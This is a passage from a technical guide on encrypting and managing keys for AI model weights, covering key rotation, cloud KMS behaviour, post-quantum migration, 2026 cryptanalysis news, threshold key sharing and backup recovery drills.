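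| Key | Revision 5: may encrypt | Revision 5: may decrypt | Revision 6 draft: may encrypt | Revision 6 draft: may decrypt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEK for stored files | Up to 2 years, or about a day or week for large volumes in a short time | Up to 3 years after encryption ends | Until it has encrypted a set amount of data | As long as the data must stay available or confidential |
| KEK for stored DEKs | Up to 2 years, or about a day or week if it wraps very many keys in a short time | Up to 3 years after wrapping ends | Until it has wrapped a set number of keys | As long as anyone needs the wrapped keys |

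Barker and Barker suggest using each DEK for only a single file or disk sector, which the developer in the worked example already does. They give no number for KEKs and say only that a compromised KEK shouldn't expose vast numbers of keys. KEK-2 wraps 500 keys. If the developer used a new KEK for each of the six months of training, a stolen one would expose about 80 checkpoints.

The draft's wording on decryption is odd in one respect, because confidentiality alone is a poor reason to keep a key. If a file must stay confidential but nobody needs to read it, it is safest once its key no longer exists.

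Revision 5 is still the version to follow, and one key in the developer's inventory exceeds its recommended limit. DEK-003, the key for the first checkpoint, stopped encrypting in September 2025 but may decrypt until March 2029, six months longer than Revision 5 recommends. The developer can re-encrypt that checkpoint by September 2028 or record why it is keeping the key for longer. Declaring a two-year originator-usage period at the start would have moved the limit to September 2030, but it would also have made the key slightly less safe by allowing it to encrypt new files for two years. The draft's limits suit stored models better because declaring a longer originator-usage period doesn't extend the time allowed for decryption.

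Barker and Barker describe all the suggested periods as order-of-magnitude guidelines. The periods depend more on how well organisations control access to keys than on the strength of the ciphers, since someone is more likely to gain access to a key in two years than in one.

According to Revision 5, a short cryptoperiod limits how much one stolen key exposes, how much ciphertext an attacker can analyse, how long attackers have to get past the controls around the key, and how long an organisation depends on one algorithm. The concern about ciphertext hardly applies to a DEK that encrypts one file once. The time available to attackers does matter, because DEK-001 has been in the memory of 200 servers, and every restart, repair or new version of the loader is another opportunity for it to leak. A compromised loader or a server missing from the data centre is therefore a better reason to change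 DEK-001 than the key reaching two years of age.

Revision 5 also warns that changing keys frequently can increase the risk where people distribute them by hand, because people make mistakes. With strong cryptography, a few well-controlled changes may be safer than many poorly controlled ones. This applies to a customer's site with no network connection, where an engineer has to bring each new DEK in person. A bad experience can also lead an organization to stop rotating keys. Microsoft stopped manually rotating a set of signing keys after an outage in 2021, which left in service an old key that the Storm-0558 hackers later used.

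### Three operations that people call rotation

A developer who says "we rotate our keys every year" could mean any of the following:

| Operation | What changes | Which thief it stops | Time in the worked example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use a new DEK for each new file | Only files created from now on | One who has an old DEK and wants newer files | None beyond normal encryption |
| Rewrap the DEKs under a new KEK | The wrapped DEKs, but not the DEKs themselves or the files | One who gets the old KEK but has no DEK wrapped under it | About 10 seconds for 502 DEKs |
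| Re-encrypt the files under new DEKs | The files and their DEKs | One who has the old DEK or the old file, but not both | 17 minutes for 2 TB; 40 days for 7 PB |

To rewrap a DEK, the KMS unwraps it with the old KEK and wraps it again with the new one. The DEK keeps its value, so the model file doesn't change, but rewrapping also doesn't help if the DEK has already leaked. The developer has to delete the old wrapped copies, including those in backups and earlier versions of stored objects. Otherwise, a thief who later obtains the old KEK can unwrap the DEK from one of those copies.

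Re-encryption replaces the DEK itself. If a thief has DEK-001 but hasn't accessed the storage bucket, the developer can make the stolen key useless by re-encrypting the model and deleting the old file. If the thief has the old file but not the DEK, the developer can make the file unreadable by re-encrypting the model and then destroying every copy of the old DEK.

If the thief already has both, all three operations are too late, because the thief can decrypt the file on their own machine without contacting the KMS. The same is true if the thief has the KEK, a DEK wrapped under it and the file.

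The developer should generate the new key independently of the old one, whichever operation it chooses. Revision 5 forbids federal applications from computing a replacement key from the old key, because anyone who had the old key and knew the method could compute the new key too.

At 20 milliseconds per request, the KMS rewraps 502 DEKs in about 10 seconds. Rewrapping can take much longer if the wrapped DEK is in the header of the model file, as in CryptoTensors. Many cloud storage services don't let a program edit part of an object, so changing a few dozen bytes in the header of a 14 TB checkpoint means writing a new 14 TB object. Storing the wrapped DEKs in a small separate file avoids that rewrite.

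The time needed to re-encrypt a model depends on how fast the developer can read, decrypt, encrypt and write the data. At 2 GB per second, the 2 TB model takes about 17 minutes per copy. The four regional copies share a DEK, so the developer can encrypt the model once and send the result to each region. The customer's 0.5 TB copy takes about four minutes to encrypt but more than an hour to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

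Each checkpoint takes nearly two hours, and all 7 PB take about 40 days on one such stream. Forty streams would finish in a day if the storage could keep up. The developer also needs room for the old and new versions of each file until it has tested the new one. Barker and Barker call the cost of changing keys "painfully high" in some cases, such as re-encrypting very large databases. They accept that an organisation may prefer to spend money on protecting a key for longer. For the checkpoints, that probably means controlling KEK-2 tightly and re-encrypting only after an incident.

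### What automatic rotation in the cloud changes

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer automatic rotation in their key management services. This rotates the key inside the KMS, which is a KEK in the worked example.

Amazon's key management service, AWS KMS, rotates a key by generating new key material under the same key identifier and access policy, once a year by default. It uses the new material to wrap new DEKs and keeps the old material to unwrap existing ones. According to Amazon's documentation, rotation doesn't replace the DEKs, re-encrypt the data or reduce the harm from a DEK that has leaked.

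To rotate a key, Google's Cloud KMS creates a new version and makes it the primary version, which handles all new encryption. Earlier versions can still decrypt data until the customer disables or destroys them, and rotation doesn't re-encrypt existing data.

Microsoft's Azure Key Vault also creates a new version of a key when the key is rotated. Azure's storage service can detect the new version and rewrap the key that protects the customer's account, but it does not re-encrypt the stored data. A developer that encrypts its own model files has to rewrap the DEKs itself. It also has to record which version wrapped each DEK, or a program may try to unwrap an older DEK with the newest version and get an error.

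Automatic rotation of KEK-2 would therefore achieve nothing. Training ended in March 2026, so later versions of the KEK would have no new DEKs to wrap, and all 500 existing DEKs would stay wrapped under the old version. The KMS console would still show the key as rotated on schedule. An auditor should ask which version wraps each DEK and whether the old versions can still decrypt.

Google and Microsoft let a customer disable an old key version after rewrapping everything it had wrapped. Amazon keeps the old key material it generated until the customer deletes the whole key. To retire that material, the customer has to create a separate KMS key, rewrap the DEKs under it, and then disable the old key.

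### Updatable encryption

With ordinary re-encryption, some machine has to hold both DEKs and the plaintext. If the files are in cloud storage and the developer doesn't trust the provider with the keys, the developer has to download 7 PB, re-encrypt it, and upload it again. Researchers developed updatable encryption to solve this problem. The developer sends the provider a short value, called an update token, which the provider uses to convert the ciphertext from the old key to the new one without learning the plaintext.

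One construction comes from *Key Homomorphic PRFs and Their Applications* (Boneh, Lewi and colleagues, 2013). It uses a function F that turns a key k and a nonce n into keystream, and whose outputs add up in the same way as the keys:

F(k₁, n) + F(k₂, n) = F(k₁ + k₂, n)

The ciphertext is c = m + F(k, n), where m is a block of the file. To change to a new key k′, the developer sends the token Δ = k′ − k. The provider calculates F(Δ, n) and adds it to the ciphertext:

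c + F(Δ, n) = m + F(k, n) + F(k′ − k, n) = m + F(k′, n)

The result is the same block encrypted under k′. AES doesn't have this property, so a token for AES would be the difference between two keystreams, which is as long as the file and would save nothing.

In *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes* (2020), Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues built two faster schemes. The first uses only symmetric algorithms and encrypts almost as fast as AES. However, the owner must set a maximum number of key changes in advance, and decryption slows with each change. The second allows nearly unlimited key changes and decrypted faster than the first after about fifty.

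For model files, the benefit would be modest. The developer avoids transferring the files or trusting the provider with the keys, but the provider still has to read and write all 7 PB. In the simple scheme above, anyone who has the old key and intercepts the token can add them to get the new key. NIST hasn't approved an updatable scheme, so a developer who needs validated cryptographic modules can't use one. A developer willing to trust a TEE can get much the same benefit with approved algorithms by re-encrypting inside a TEE near the storage.

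### Changing a DEK while the model is in service

Suppose the developer decides to replace DEK-001 while 200 servers are running the model. It can make the change in stages, keeping a way back until the end:

1. Generate the new DEK, wrap it under KEK-1 and add it to the inventory.
2. Encrypt the model under the new DEK as a separate file, and test the file on another machine.
3. Allow the servers to request either DEK.
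4. Point five servers to the new file, restart them, and check that they load the right weights and answer test questions as before.
5. Move the remaining servers over, one region at a time.
6. Suspend the old DEK, so that the KMS refuses requests for it, and watch the log.
7. When refusals have stopped and every job that reads the model has run at least once, delete the old file and destroy the old DEK.

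Suspending the old DEK before destroying it shows what still depends on it while the developer can reverse the change. A quantisation job that runs once a month may not appear in the log for weeks. If the developer destroys the DEK after three days with no logged requests, it may discover later that the job can only read the old file.

A failed changeover can stay hidden for a long time because a running server already has the decrypted weights in memory and doesn't need the DEK again until it restarts. If the developer mistakenly removes the servers' permission to use the new DEK, users notice nothing at first. The service then loses servers one by one as they crash or restart, and it can't add more when demand rises. A power cut that restarts all 200 at once would take down the whole service. Restarting a few servers on purpose after every change to a key or policy reveals the problem while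 the others are still working.

The type of error helps identify the cause. If the KMS refuses a request, the permission or key state is wrong. If the KMS returns a DEK but the tag on the first chunk fails, the server probably has the new DEK and the old file, or the reverse. If only one region fails, its copy of the file may not have arrived. Engineers under pressure may be tempted to load an unencrypted copy to restore the service, so the developer should prepare a quicker fix, which is to point the servers back to the old file and reactivate its DEK.

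### Recording a wrapped key now and opening it later

The procedures so far replace one AES key with another, but some DEKs are sent or stored under public-key encryption, which a large quantum computer could break. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a related problem involving points on a curve. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could solve both problems efficiently and calculate a private key from the public key.

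Vought's June 2026 memo to federal agencies states that no such computer is yet known to exist but that one may appear in the coming decade. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings from Microsoft and others that one could appear within five years. Attackers can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the computer exists, a tactic security agencies call "harvest now, decrypt later".

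DEK-001 is encrypted with the TEE's one-time public key and sent to the TEE over a TLS connection. If the one-time key and the TLS connection both use RSA or elliptic curves, an attacker who records a few kilobytes of traffic and copies the encrypted model can later calculate the private keys, recover the DEK and decrypt all 2 TB. Discarding the one-time private key after use doesn't help, because the attacker can calculate it from the public key.

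Other parts of the system are exposed in different ways:

| Where the system uses RSA or elliptic curves | What a recording made today could reveal later | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-time key pair in the TEE | The DEK | Use ML-KEM, alone or in a hybrid |
| TLS connection to the KMS | Everything sent over it, including credentials | Use TLS 1.3 with a hybrid key exchange |
| RSA KEK for stored DEKs | The DEK, from the copy stored with the file | Rewrap under an AES-256 KEK |
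| RSA key built into a phone or robot | The model's AES key, which other devices may share | Replace the hardware or its key-exchange firmware |
| Signatures on attestations and model files | Nothing, since an attacker gains only by forging new ones | Move to ML-DSA or SLH-DSA before a quantum computer exists |

The RSA KEK deserves attention first because an attacker can obtain the wrapped DEK without watching the network. The wrapped DEK is usually stored next to the model file, so one copy of the storage bucket contains everything needed to decrypt the model except the private key. Azure's standard vaults have long used RSA keys for wrapping, with AES keys available only in a separate service, so a developer on Azure should check whether its KEK is RSA.

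Whether this matters depends on how long the weights must stay secret. If a thief decrypts a 2026 model in 2031, free models may already be better. But a model that can help design weapons, or one fine-tuned on patients' records, could still do harm. Training methods that a rival could infer from the checkpoints may also stay valuable longer than the model.

### Why AES-256 can stay

Shor's algorithm doesn't work on AES. The best general quantum attack on a symmetric cipher is Grover's algorithm, which finds the key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. For AES-256, that reduces 2^256 attempts to about 2^128, which is still far too many to carry out. Adding machines also helps little, since a hundred quantum computers would finish only ten times sooner than one.

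MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's view that its approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security meet at least the lowest of its five post-quantum categories. The developer therefore doesn't have to spend 40 days re-encrypting its checkpoints merely because of quantum computers. Vought's memo could mislead an auditor on this point because, under its list of vulnerable algorithms, it advises that "symmetric-key-based protocols should also be avoided", without explaining why. Vought probably didn't mean AES encryption of stored files, given NIST's report and the memo's list, which names only public-key algorithms.

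Re-encryption is worthwhile in one case, when an attacker may have recorded the delivery of a DEK but hasn't copied the file. The developer can then encrypt the file under a new DEK and deliver that key with post-quantum protection, so that decrypting the recording would reveal only the retired key.

### Moving key delivery to ML-KEM

NIST standardised ML-KEM as FIPS 203 in August 2024 to replace RSA and elliptic curves in this role. ML-KEM relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is a key-encapsulation mechanism, which NIST's *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* defines as a set of algorithms that two parties can use to establish a shared secret key over a public channel.

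ML-KEM can't simply take RSA's place in the software. With RSA, the KMS can encrypt a DEK that already exists. With ML-KEM, the algorithm produces a new random secret, and neither side chooses its value. The exchange between the TEE and the KMS therefore needs an extra step:

1. The TEE generates an ML-KEM key pair and includes the public key, or a hash of it, in its attestation.
2. The KMS checks the attestation and uses the public key to generate a shared secret and a ciphertext.
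3. The KMS wraps the DEK with AES, using a key it derives from the shared secret, and sends the wrapped DEK and the ciphertext.
4. The TEE uses its private key and the ciphertext to recover the shared secret, and then unwraps the DEK.

ML-KEM keys are also larger. An elliptic-curve public key can be 32 bytes long, while the public key for ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, is 1,568 bytes. The difference doesn't matter to a server loading terabytes, but the larger key may not fit in older message formats. Intel's and AMD's attestation documents leave only 64 bytes for data from the program, so the TEE may have to include a hash of the key and send the key separately.

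A cautious developer can use a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange. Each produces a shared secret, and both sides feed the two secrets into a key-derivation function, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. Vought describes the standard way to do this in TLS 1.3, where the client offers both kinds of key in its first message, and requires agencies to support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030. He also calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". For key release, the extra computation is trivial because a server fetches a DEK only when it starts, so the added complexity is a better reason to hesitate.

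Signature algorithms can be replaced a little later because a recorded signature contains no secret. But the chips that sign attestations stay in service for years, and their signing keys may be impossible to update. If an attacker could calculate a signing key from its public key, the KMS would accept forged evidence and release the DEK, as it does after a physical attack on a TEE. Vought wants hardware attestation to move to post-quantum algorithms for this reason. Developers who buy servers now should ask whether the attestation keys can be updated.

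### Deadlines

In June 2026, the White House ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. It also gave regulators until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring certain contractors to comply with NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. An AI developer that sells to the government may therefore face a contractual deadline.

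NIST published its final transition report on 27 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to deprecate the vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Users may continue to use deprecated algorithms at their own risk, but nobody following NIST's standards may use disallowed ones to protect anything new. Past transitions took 10 to 20 years from standardization to full use. Coker quotes NIST's warning that the deadlines "leave little margin" and reports that agencies should start with data that is especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time.

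On 3 December, NIST announced that it would publish a more aggressive timetable than the one above and reassess how much longer the old algorithms can provide adequate protection. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that the agency gave no new dates. A developer planning a migration now should treat 2030 as the latest reasonable date for key delivery.

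### The cryptanalysis news of 2026

NIST changed its plans partly because AI systems had begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. The public results concern several algorithms and have different consequences for an encrypted model.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other is a new attack on AES with fewer rounds, the repeated steps that scramble each block. Full AES-256 uses 14 rounds, and cryptographers study shortened versions to see how much safety margin a cipher has. Anthropic stated that neither attack affected any production system.

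In September, PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, had been factored with the help of AI. Until that month, the public record was 829 bits, set in 2020. The work used ordinary computers, so this attack doesn't depend on progress in quantum hardware. NIST already disallows 1,024-bit RSA keys for new protection, and the result leaves older ones with little safety margin.

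NIST rates RSA at about 80 bits of security with 1,024-bit keys and 112 bits with 2,048-bit keys, so factoring the longer key takes roughly 2^32, or about 4 billion, times as much work with known methods. The developer should therefore search the inventory, old backups and HSM settings for 1,024-bit RSA keys. If one of them ever wrapped a DEK that still opens a model file, the developer should treat that DEK as exposed and re-encrypt the file.

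On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, including a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that the new method beats earlier ones only on problems much larger than those the standards use. At the standard sizes, it needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The panel and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to continue migrating and to design systems whose algorithms they can replace quickly.

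Two days later, US security agencies acknowledged that AI companies had made discoveries with implications for cryptography in use today. The agencies said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The National Security Agency (NSA) also told agencies that run national security systems to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately.

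OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies stated that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, aren't an immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods.

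The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The recommended remedy, moving to post-quantum cryptography, suggests a problem with today's public-key algorithms, because that move wouldn't fix a weakness in AES. The companies haven't confirmed this inference. If it is right and the attacks work on ordinary computers, someone could decrypt recorded key deliveries years before a quantum computer could.

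More findings may follow, because OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be continuing their cryptography research even though The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to suspend it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Both have also brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft had previously set a deadline of 2029, Coker reports. Since OpenAI and Anthropic know the weaknesses, their new date is better evidence of urgency than the older public deadlines.

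A developer that moves to ML-KEM may have to change again if someone finds a serious attack on lattices. NIST uses the term cryptographic agility for the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. For model files, this means recording the algorithm with each wrapped DEK, choosing algorithms in configuration files instead of program code, and buying a KMS and HSMs that support more than one kind of key. Vought adds that administrators should be able to restrict devices to acceptable algorithms, since an attacker could otherwise get two machines to use an old, weak one. The developer can test this on one archived checkpoint by rewrapping its DEK with a different algorithm, loading the checkpoint on a test server, and confirming that the KMS refuses a request that uses the old algorithm.

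## Backing up, archiving and recovering keys

A second copy of a key gives a thief another place to steal it from, so keeping only one copy is best for secrecy. But with only one copy, the developer can lose its model to a single fault. If KEK-1 and KEK-2 exist only in one HSM and that HSM fails, the developer still has every encrypted file and all 502 wrapped DEKs, but can't unwrap the DEKs to decrypt the weights. Guessing the keys is not feasible, because a billion machines that each tried a billion 256-bit keys per second would need more than 10^51 years.

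As soon as the HSM failed, the checkpoints would be unreadable. The 200 inference servers would keep answering users until they restarted, but the developer probably couldn't recover the model from them, since a well-built loader has no way to export weights from its TEE. The developer would have to train the model again.

Barker and Barker acknowledge that secrecy and continuity conflict here. Each extra copy makes recovery more likely, but it also gives attackers another storage site to break into and another custodian to corrupt.

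### Backup and archive

SP 800-57 defines a backup as a separate copy of a key that is still within its cryptoperiod. An archive holds keys that someone may need after their cryptoperiod has ended. Backups and archives can use the same storage media, but they follow different rules.

A backup should last at least as long as the working copy, and the developer should remove it once nobody needs the key for normal operations. An archive may have to last for decades. Barker and Barker require a trusted party to maintain the archive separately from operational data, and they recommend keeping several copies in different places. After using an archived key to decrypt a file, the developer must erase the key from the machine that used it, but the archive keeps its copy.

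The draft says it may be prudent to archive a key on the day it becomes active. This makes sense for model files, because a DEK stops encrypting almost immediately but may be needed for decryption for years.

NIST lets each organisation decide which keys must be recoverable. If the developer decides that a key must be recoverable, it has to back up or archive the key, or be able to derive it again, and the key's metadata must be recoverable too. If the developer can manage without a key, not saving it may be safer. The developer can manage without DEK-002, for example, by making another 4-bit copy from the full model and encrypting it under a new key, but it has no such substitute for KEK-2.

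Envelope encryption makes most of the keys easy to back up. A 256-bit DEK takes up 40 bytes after AES Key Wrap, so all 502 fit in about 20 kilobytes, and they are useless to anyone who can't use the KEKs. The developer can keep several copies, so that one damaged header doesn't make a 14 TB checkpoint impossible to decrypt. The two KEKs need much more care.

An appendix to the draft goes through the key types one by one. These are the ones that matter most for a model:

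| Key | Back up? | Archive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DEK for a stored file | Yes | Yes, while anyone may need the file |
| KEK for stored DEKs | Allowed | Yes, or keep it offline, for example in a safe that takes two people to open |
| Private key that unwraps stored DEKs | Yes, or archive it | Yes, or back it up, while anyone needs those DEKs |
| Private key that signs model files | Usually not | No |
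| Public key that verifies those signatures | Yes, unless a certificate already provides it | Yes, while anyone needs to verify them |
| Private key that proves a server's identity | Only if a replacement would take too long | No |
| Key inside a random number generator | No | No |

Losing a signing key does little harm, because the public key still verifies old signatures and the developer can create a new pair. A stray copy does more harm, because whoever has it can sign a sabotaged model in the developer's name. Barker and Barker suggest preparing a second key pair in advance instead of backing up the first.

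The draft contradicts itself about the one-time private keys used in key agreement, such as an elliptic-curve key that a TEE generates to receive a DEK. A table allows organisations to back up these keys, but the appendix forbids it, citing another NIST standard that requires organisations to destroy them immediately after use. The developer should follow the appendix, because anyone who had recorded the key delivery could use a saved one-time key to recover the DEK.

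### Ways to copy a KEK

| Method | What a thief needs | How the developer could still lose the KEK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy from one HSM to another | Control of either HSM, or permission to use the KEK in it | A firmware fault or mistaken deletion affects both HSMs |
| Wrapped export, a file that holds the KEK encrypted under another key | The file and the other key | The developer loses the file or the other key |
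| Copy in a second cloud region | Control of the cloud account, or of the provider | The provider closes the account, or an administrator deletes both copies |
| Shares split among people | Enough shares to rebuild the KEK | Too many people lose their shares |

A second HSM or region is best for everyday failures because it can take over within minutes and nobody has to handle a key. Neither helps much if an administrator deletes keys by mistake or out of malice, so the developer also needs a copy that no administrator can reach alone. One solution is to store a wrapped export offline and split the wrapping key among several people.

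Many cloud KMSs won't export a KEK that they generated. A developer that wants its own backup can generate the KEK in its own HSM and import it into the cloud, an approach known as "bring your own key". Or it can wrap every DEK twice, once under the cloud KEK and once under a recovery key that it keeps offline, so that it can still open its files if the provider closes the account.

### How threshold sharing works

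Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key into n shares. Any t shares can rebuild the key, while fewer than t reveal nothing about it. If the key were instead cut into three pieces for three people, each person would know a third of it, and losing any piece would make the key unusable.

Take a 2-of-3 scheme with a very small secret, the number 7. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, much as hours do on a clock. The HSM picks a random number, say 3, and calculates f(x) = 7 + 3x for each holder:

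f(1) = 10

f(2) = 13 = 2 (mod 11)

f(3) = 16 = 5 (mod 11)

Two points determine a straight line, and the secret is the line's value at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from f(1) to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on through all 11 possible secrets. The HSM chose the slope at random, so every secret remains equally likely.

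For a 256-bit key, the modulus is a prime larger than 2^256. A 3-of-5 scheme adds a random multiple of x², because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Shamir's scheme doesn't detect errors, so if one holder supplies a damaged share, the calculation produces the wrong key. The holders also have to combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the rebuilt key. Entering the shares directly into an HSM reduces this risk.

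With threshold cryptography, each holder performs part of the decryption, so the whole key never exists in one place. NIST has issued a final call for such schemes. According to ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), a notice for a conference talk, the call will lead to a public body of reference material, so a standard is still some way off.

### The chances of loss and theft

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share, independently of the others. A t-of-n key becomes unrecoverable when at least n − t + 1 holders lose theirs. If p is the chance of losing one share, the chance of losing the key is:

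P(loss) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from n − t + 1 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of n. For a 2-of-3 scheme, the sum is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%. For a 3-of-3 scheme, it is simpler to subtract the chance that everyone keeps their share from one: 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or about 14%.

The same sum gives the risk of theft if p is the chance that a thief obtains a given share and k runs from t to n. With 5% for both risks, the results are:

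| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three complete copies | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-3 shares | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 shares | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2-of-5 shares | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3-of-5 shares | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Splitting a key into three shares and requiring all three to recover it makes loss almost three times as likely as with a single copy. A 3-of-5 scheme, in which any three of five shares recover the key, makes both loss and theft less likely than with a single copy, but it requires finding five reliable people.

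These figures understate the risk if one event can affect several shares. All five holders might keep their shares in the same building, on the same model of smart card or in the same password manager, or a round of layoffs might remove most of them at once. If there is a 1% chance of an event that destroys every share, the risk of loss with 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. Adding more holders would hardly reduce it, because the 1% would remain. The same applies to theft if an attacker can take over the software that manages all the holders' laptops. A developer with five holders will usually gain more by moving one share to another city, organisation or type of storage than by recruiting a sixth holder.

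### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society for cryptographers, used a 3-of-3 arrangement for its 2025 election. IACR (2025) scheduled voting from 13 October to 14 November to fill three director and four officer positions. The Helios voting system encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key material. Decryption required all three, so that no two could collude to read individual votes.

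One trustee then irretrievably lost their private key. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement reproduced in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*. The association still had the encrypted votes but had no technical way to obtain the result. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* names the trustee as Moti Yung, a well-known cryptographer.

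The IACR voided the election and immediately began a new one. From then on, two of the three trustees would be enough to decrypt the result, heise online's *WTF* reports. According to DIGIT, the association also introduced written procedures for trustees and replaced Yung with Michel Abdalla.

If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing their key, the new rule cuts the chance of another lost election from 14.3% to 0.7%. But any two trustees can now collude to read the votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a society that had just lost a month of voting.

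Expertise in cryptography doesn't stop people from losing keys. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had already observed that human trustees in elections rarely understand their responsibilities clearly, and written procedures address that problem more directly than a new threshold does. The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but a developer that lost KEK-2 would have to repeat six months of training to replace its checkpoints.

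### Shares held by servers

Collecting key shares from people takes too long when a server restarts at night. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, February 2026) describes a service in which machines hold the shares. The service runs language models for users who need to be able to prove that an answer came from a particular model and prompt. It encrypts and publishes each request and answer. If someone disputes an answer, a group of verifiers must decrypt the request and run it again inside TEEs.

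A method such as Shamir's secret sharing splits the decryption key into shares across n servers, and any t shares can rebuild it. Alves and colleagues do not specify n or t. Each server checks the TEE's attestation, including whether it is recent and lists approved software, then sends its share over an encrypted connection. The TEE rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the request, runs it and erases the key.

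EigenAI's key protects users' prompts and answers, not model weights, but a developer could split KEK-1 into shares in the same way. This would suit a KMS that runs inside a TEE, where a power failure could otherwise destroy the only copy of the key. With five share servers run by different organisations, and any three shares enough to rebuild the key, the KMS could recover from a restart without human help, even if two of the servers were down.

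The threshold protects against share servers that are hacked or run dishonestly. It protects much less against a forged attestation, because every server applies the same check, so one forgery could pass them all. Alves and colleagues assume that the TEEs are sound, but researchers had already extracted attestation keys from real servers with cheap equipment. Share servers are also always online, unlike a card in a safe.

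The EigenAI service changes its key periodically, and the share servers automatically refuse to rebuild a retired key. A developer that applied this rule to KEK-2 would lock itself out of its archived checkpoints.

### A recovery drill

A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. Barker and Barker recommend periodically checking the integrity of every stored copy and training people in the recovery procedures they will carry out. They also recommend a written policy on who may request a key, under what conditions, and whom to notify afterwards.

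Suppose the developer has split KEK-2 into 3-of-5 shares on smart cards, and wants to know whether it could recover from the loss of its HSMs. A drill could go like this:

1. Two managers who hold no shares approve a written request that names the key, the reason, the date and the test file. All five holders are told, and each confirms the request by calling a number they already have, because a fake drill would be a good way to collect shares.
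2. Engineers set up a spare HSM and a test server in a locked room, with no connection to the production KMS. Otherwise, the test could succeed by quietly using the working copy of KEK-2.
3. Three holders insert their cards in turn. None of them sees another's share.
4. The HSM rebuilds KEK-2 and calculates a short check value, which the engineers compare with the one in the inventory.
5. An auditor picks a checkpoint at random. The HSM unwraps its DEK, and the test server decrypts every chunk and compares the file's hash with the one recorded before encryption.
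6. The server loads the checkpoint and runs a few training steps, and the engineers compare the results with the original training log.
7. The engineers erase the keys and the decrypted checkpoint, and record how long each step took and what went wrong.

The audit log should record who took part and what they did, but never the recovered key. Each drill tests only three of the five cards, so the next drill should include the two holders who didn't take part in the last one.

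| What goes wrong | Likely cause | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than three holders have a working card and PIN | Lost cards, forgotten PINs, or people who have left | Issue new shares while the production HSM still has KEK-2 |
| The check value is wrong | A damaged share, or one from an older set | Try other combinations of three to find the bad share |
| KEK-2 is right but the DEK won't unwrap | A damaged wrapped DEK, or one under a different version of the KEK | Look for another copy and correct the inventory |
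| The DEK unwraps but a chunk's tag fails | A damaged or mismatched file | Restore the file from another copy |
| The file decrypts but won't load | Missing or incompatible software | Archive the right software with the checkpoint |
| Everything works but takes four days | Holders who are hard to reach, or slow storage | Decide whether the business could wait that long |

Restoring the real KEK exposes it to some risk, so a developer could practise with a dummy key instead, but that would test the people and equipment without testing the five real cards. A reasonable compromise is to use the real key once a year and a dummy key whenever a holder or any equipment changes.

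In a real emergency, the developer should consider why the key went missing. A failed HSM probably hasn't exposed the key, but someone may have stolen a missing backup card. If a lost key may have been compromised, Barker and Barker require replacing it as soon as possible after recovery.

### Keeping retired models

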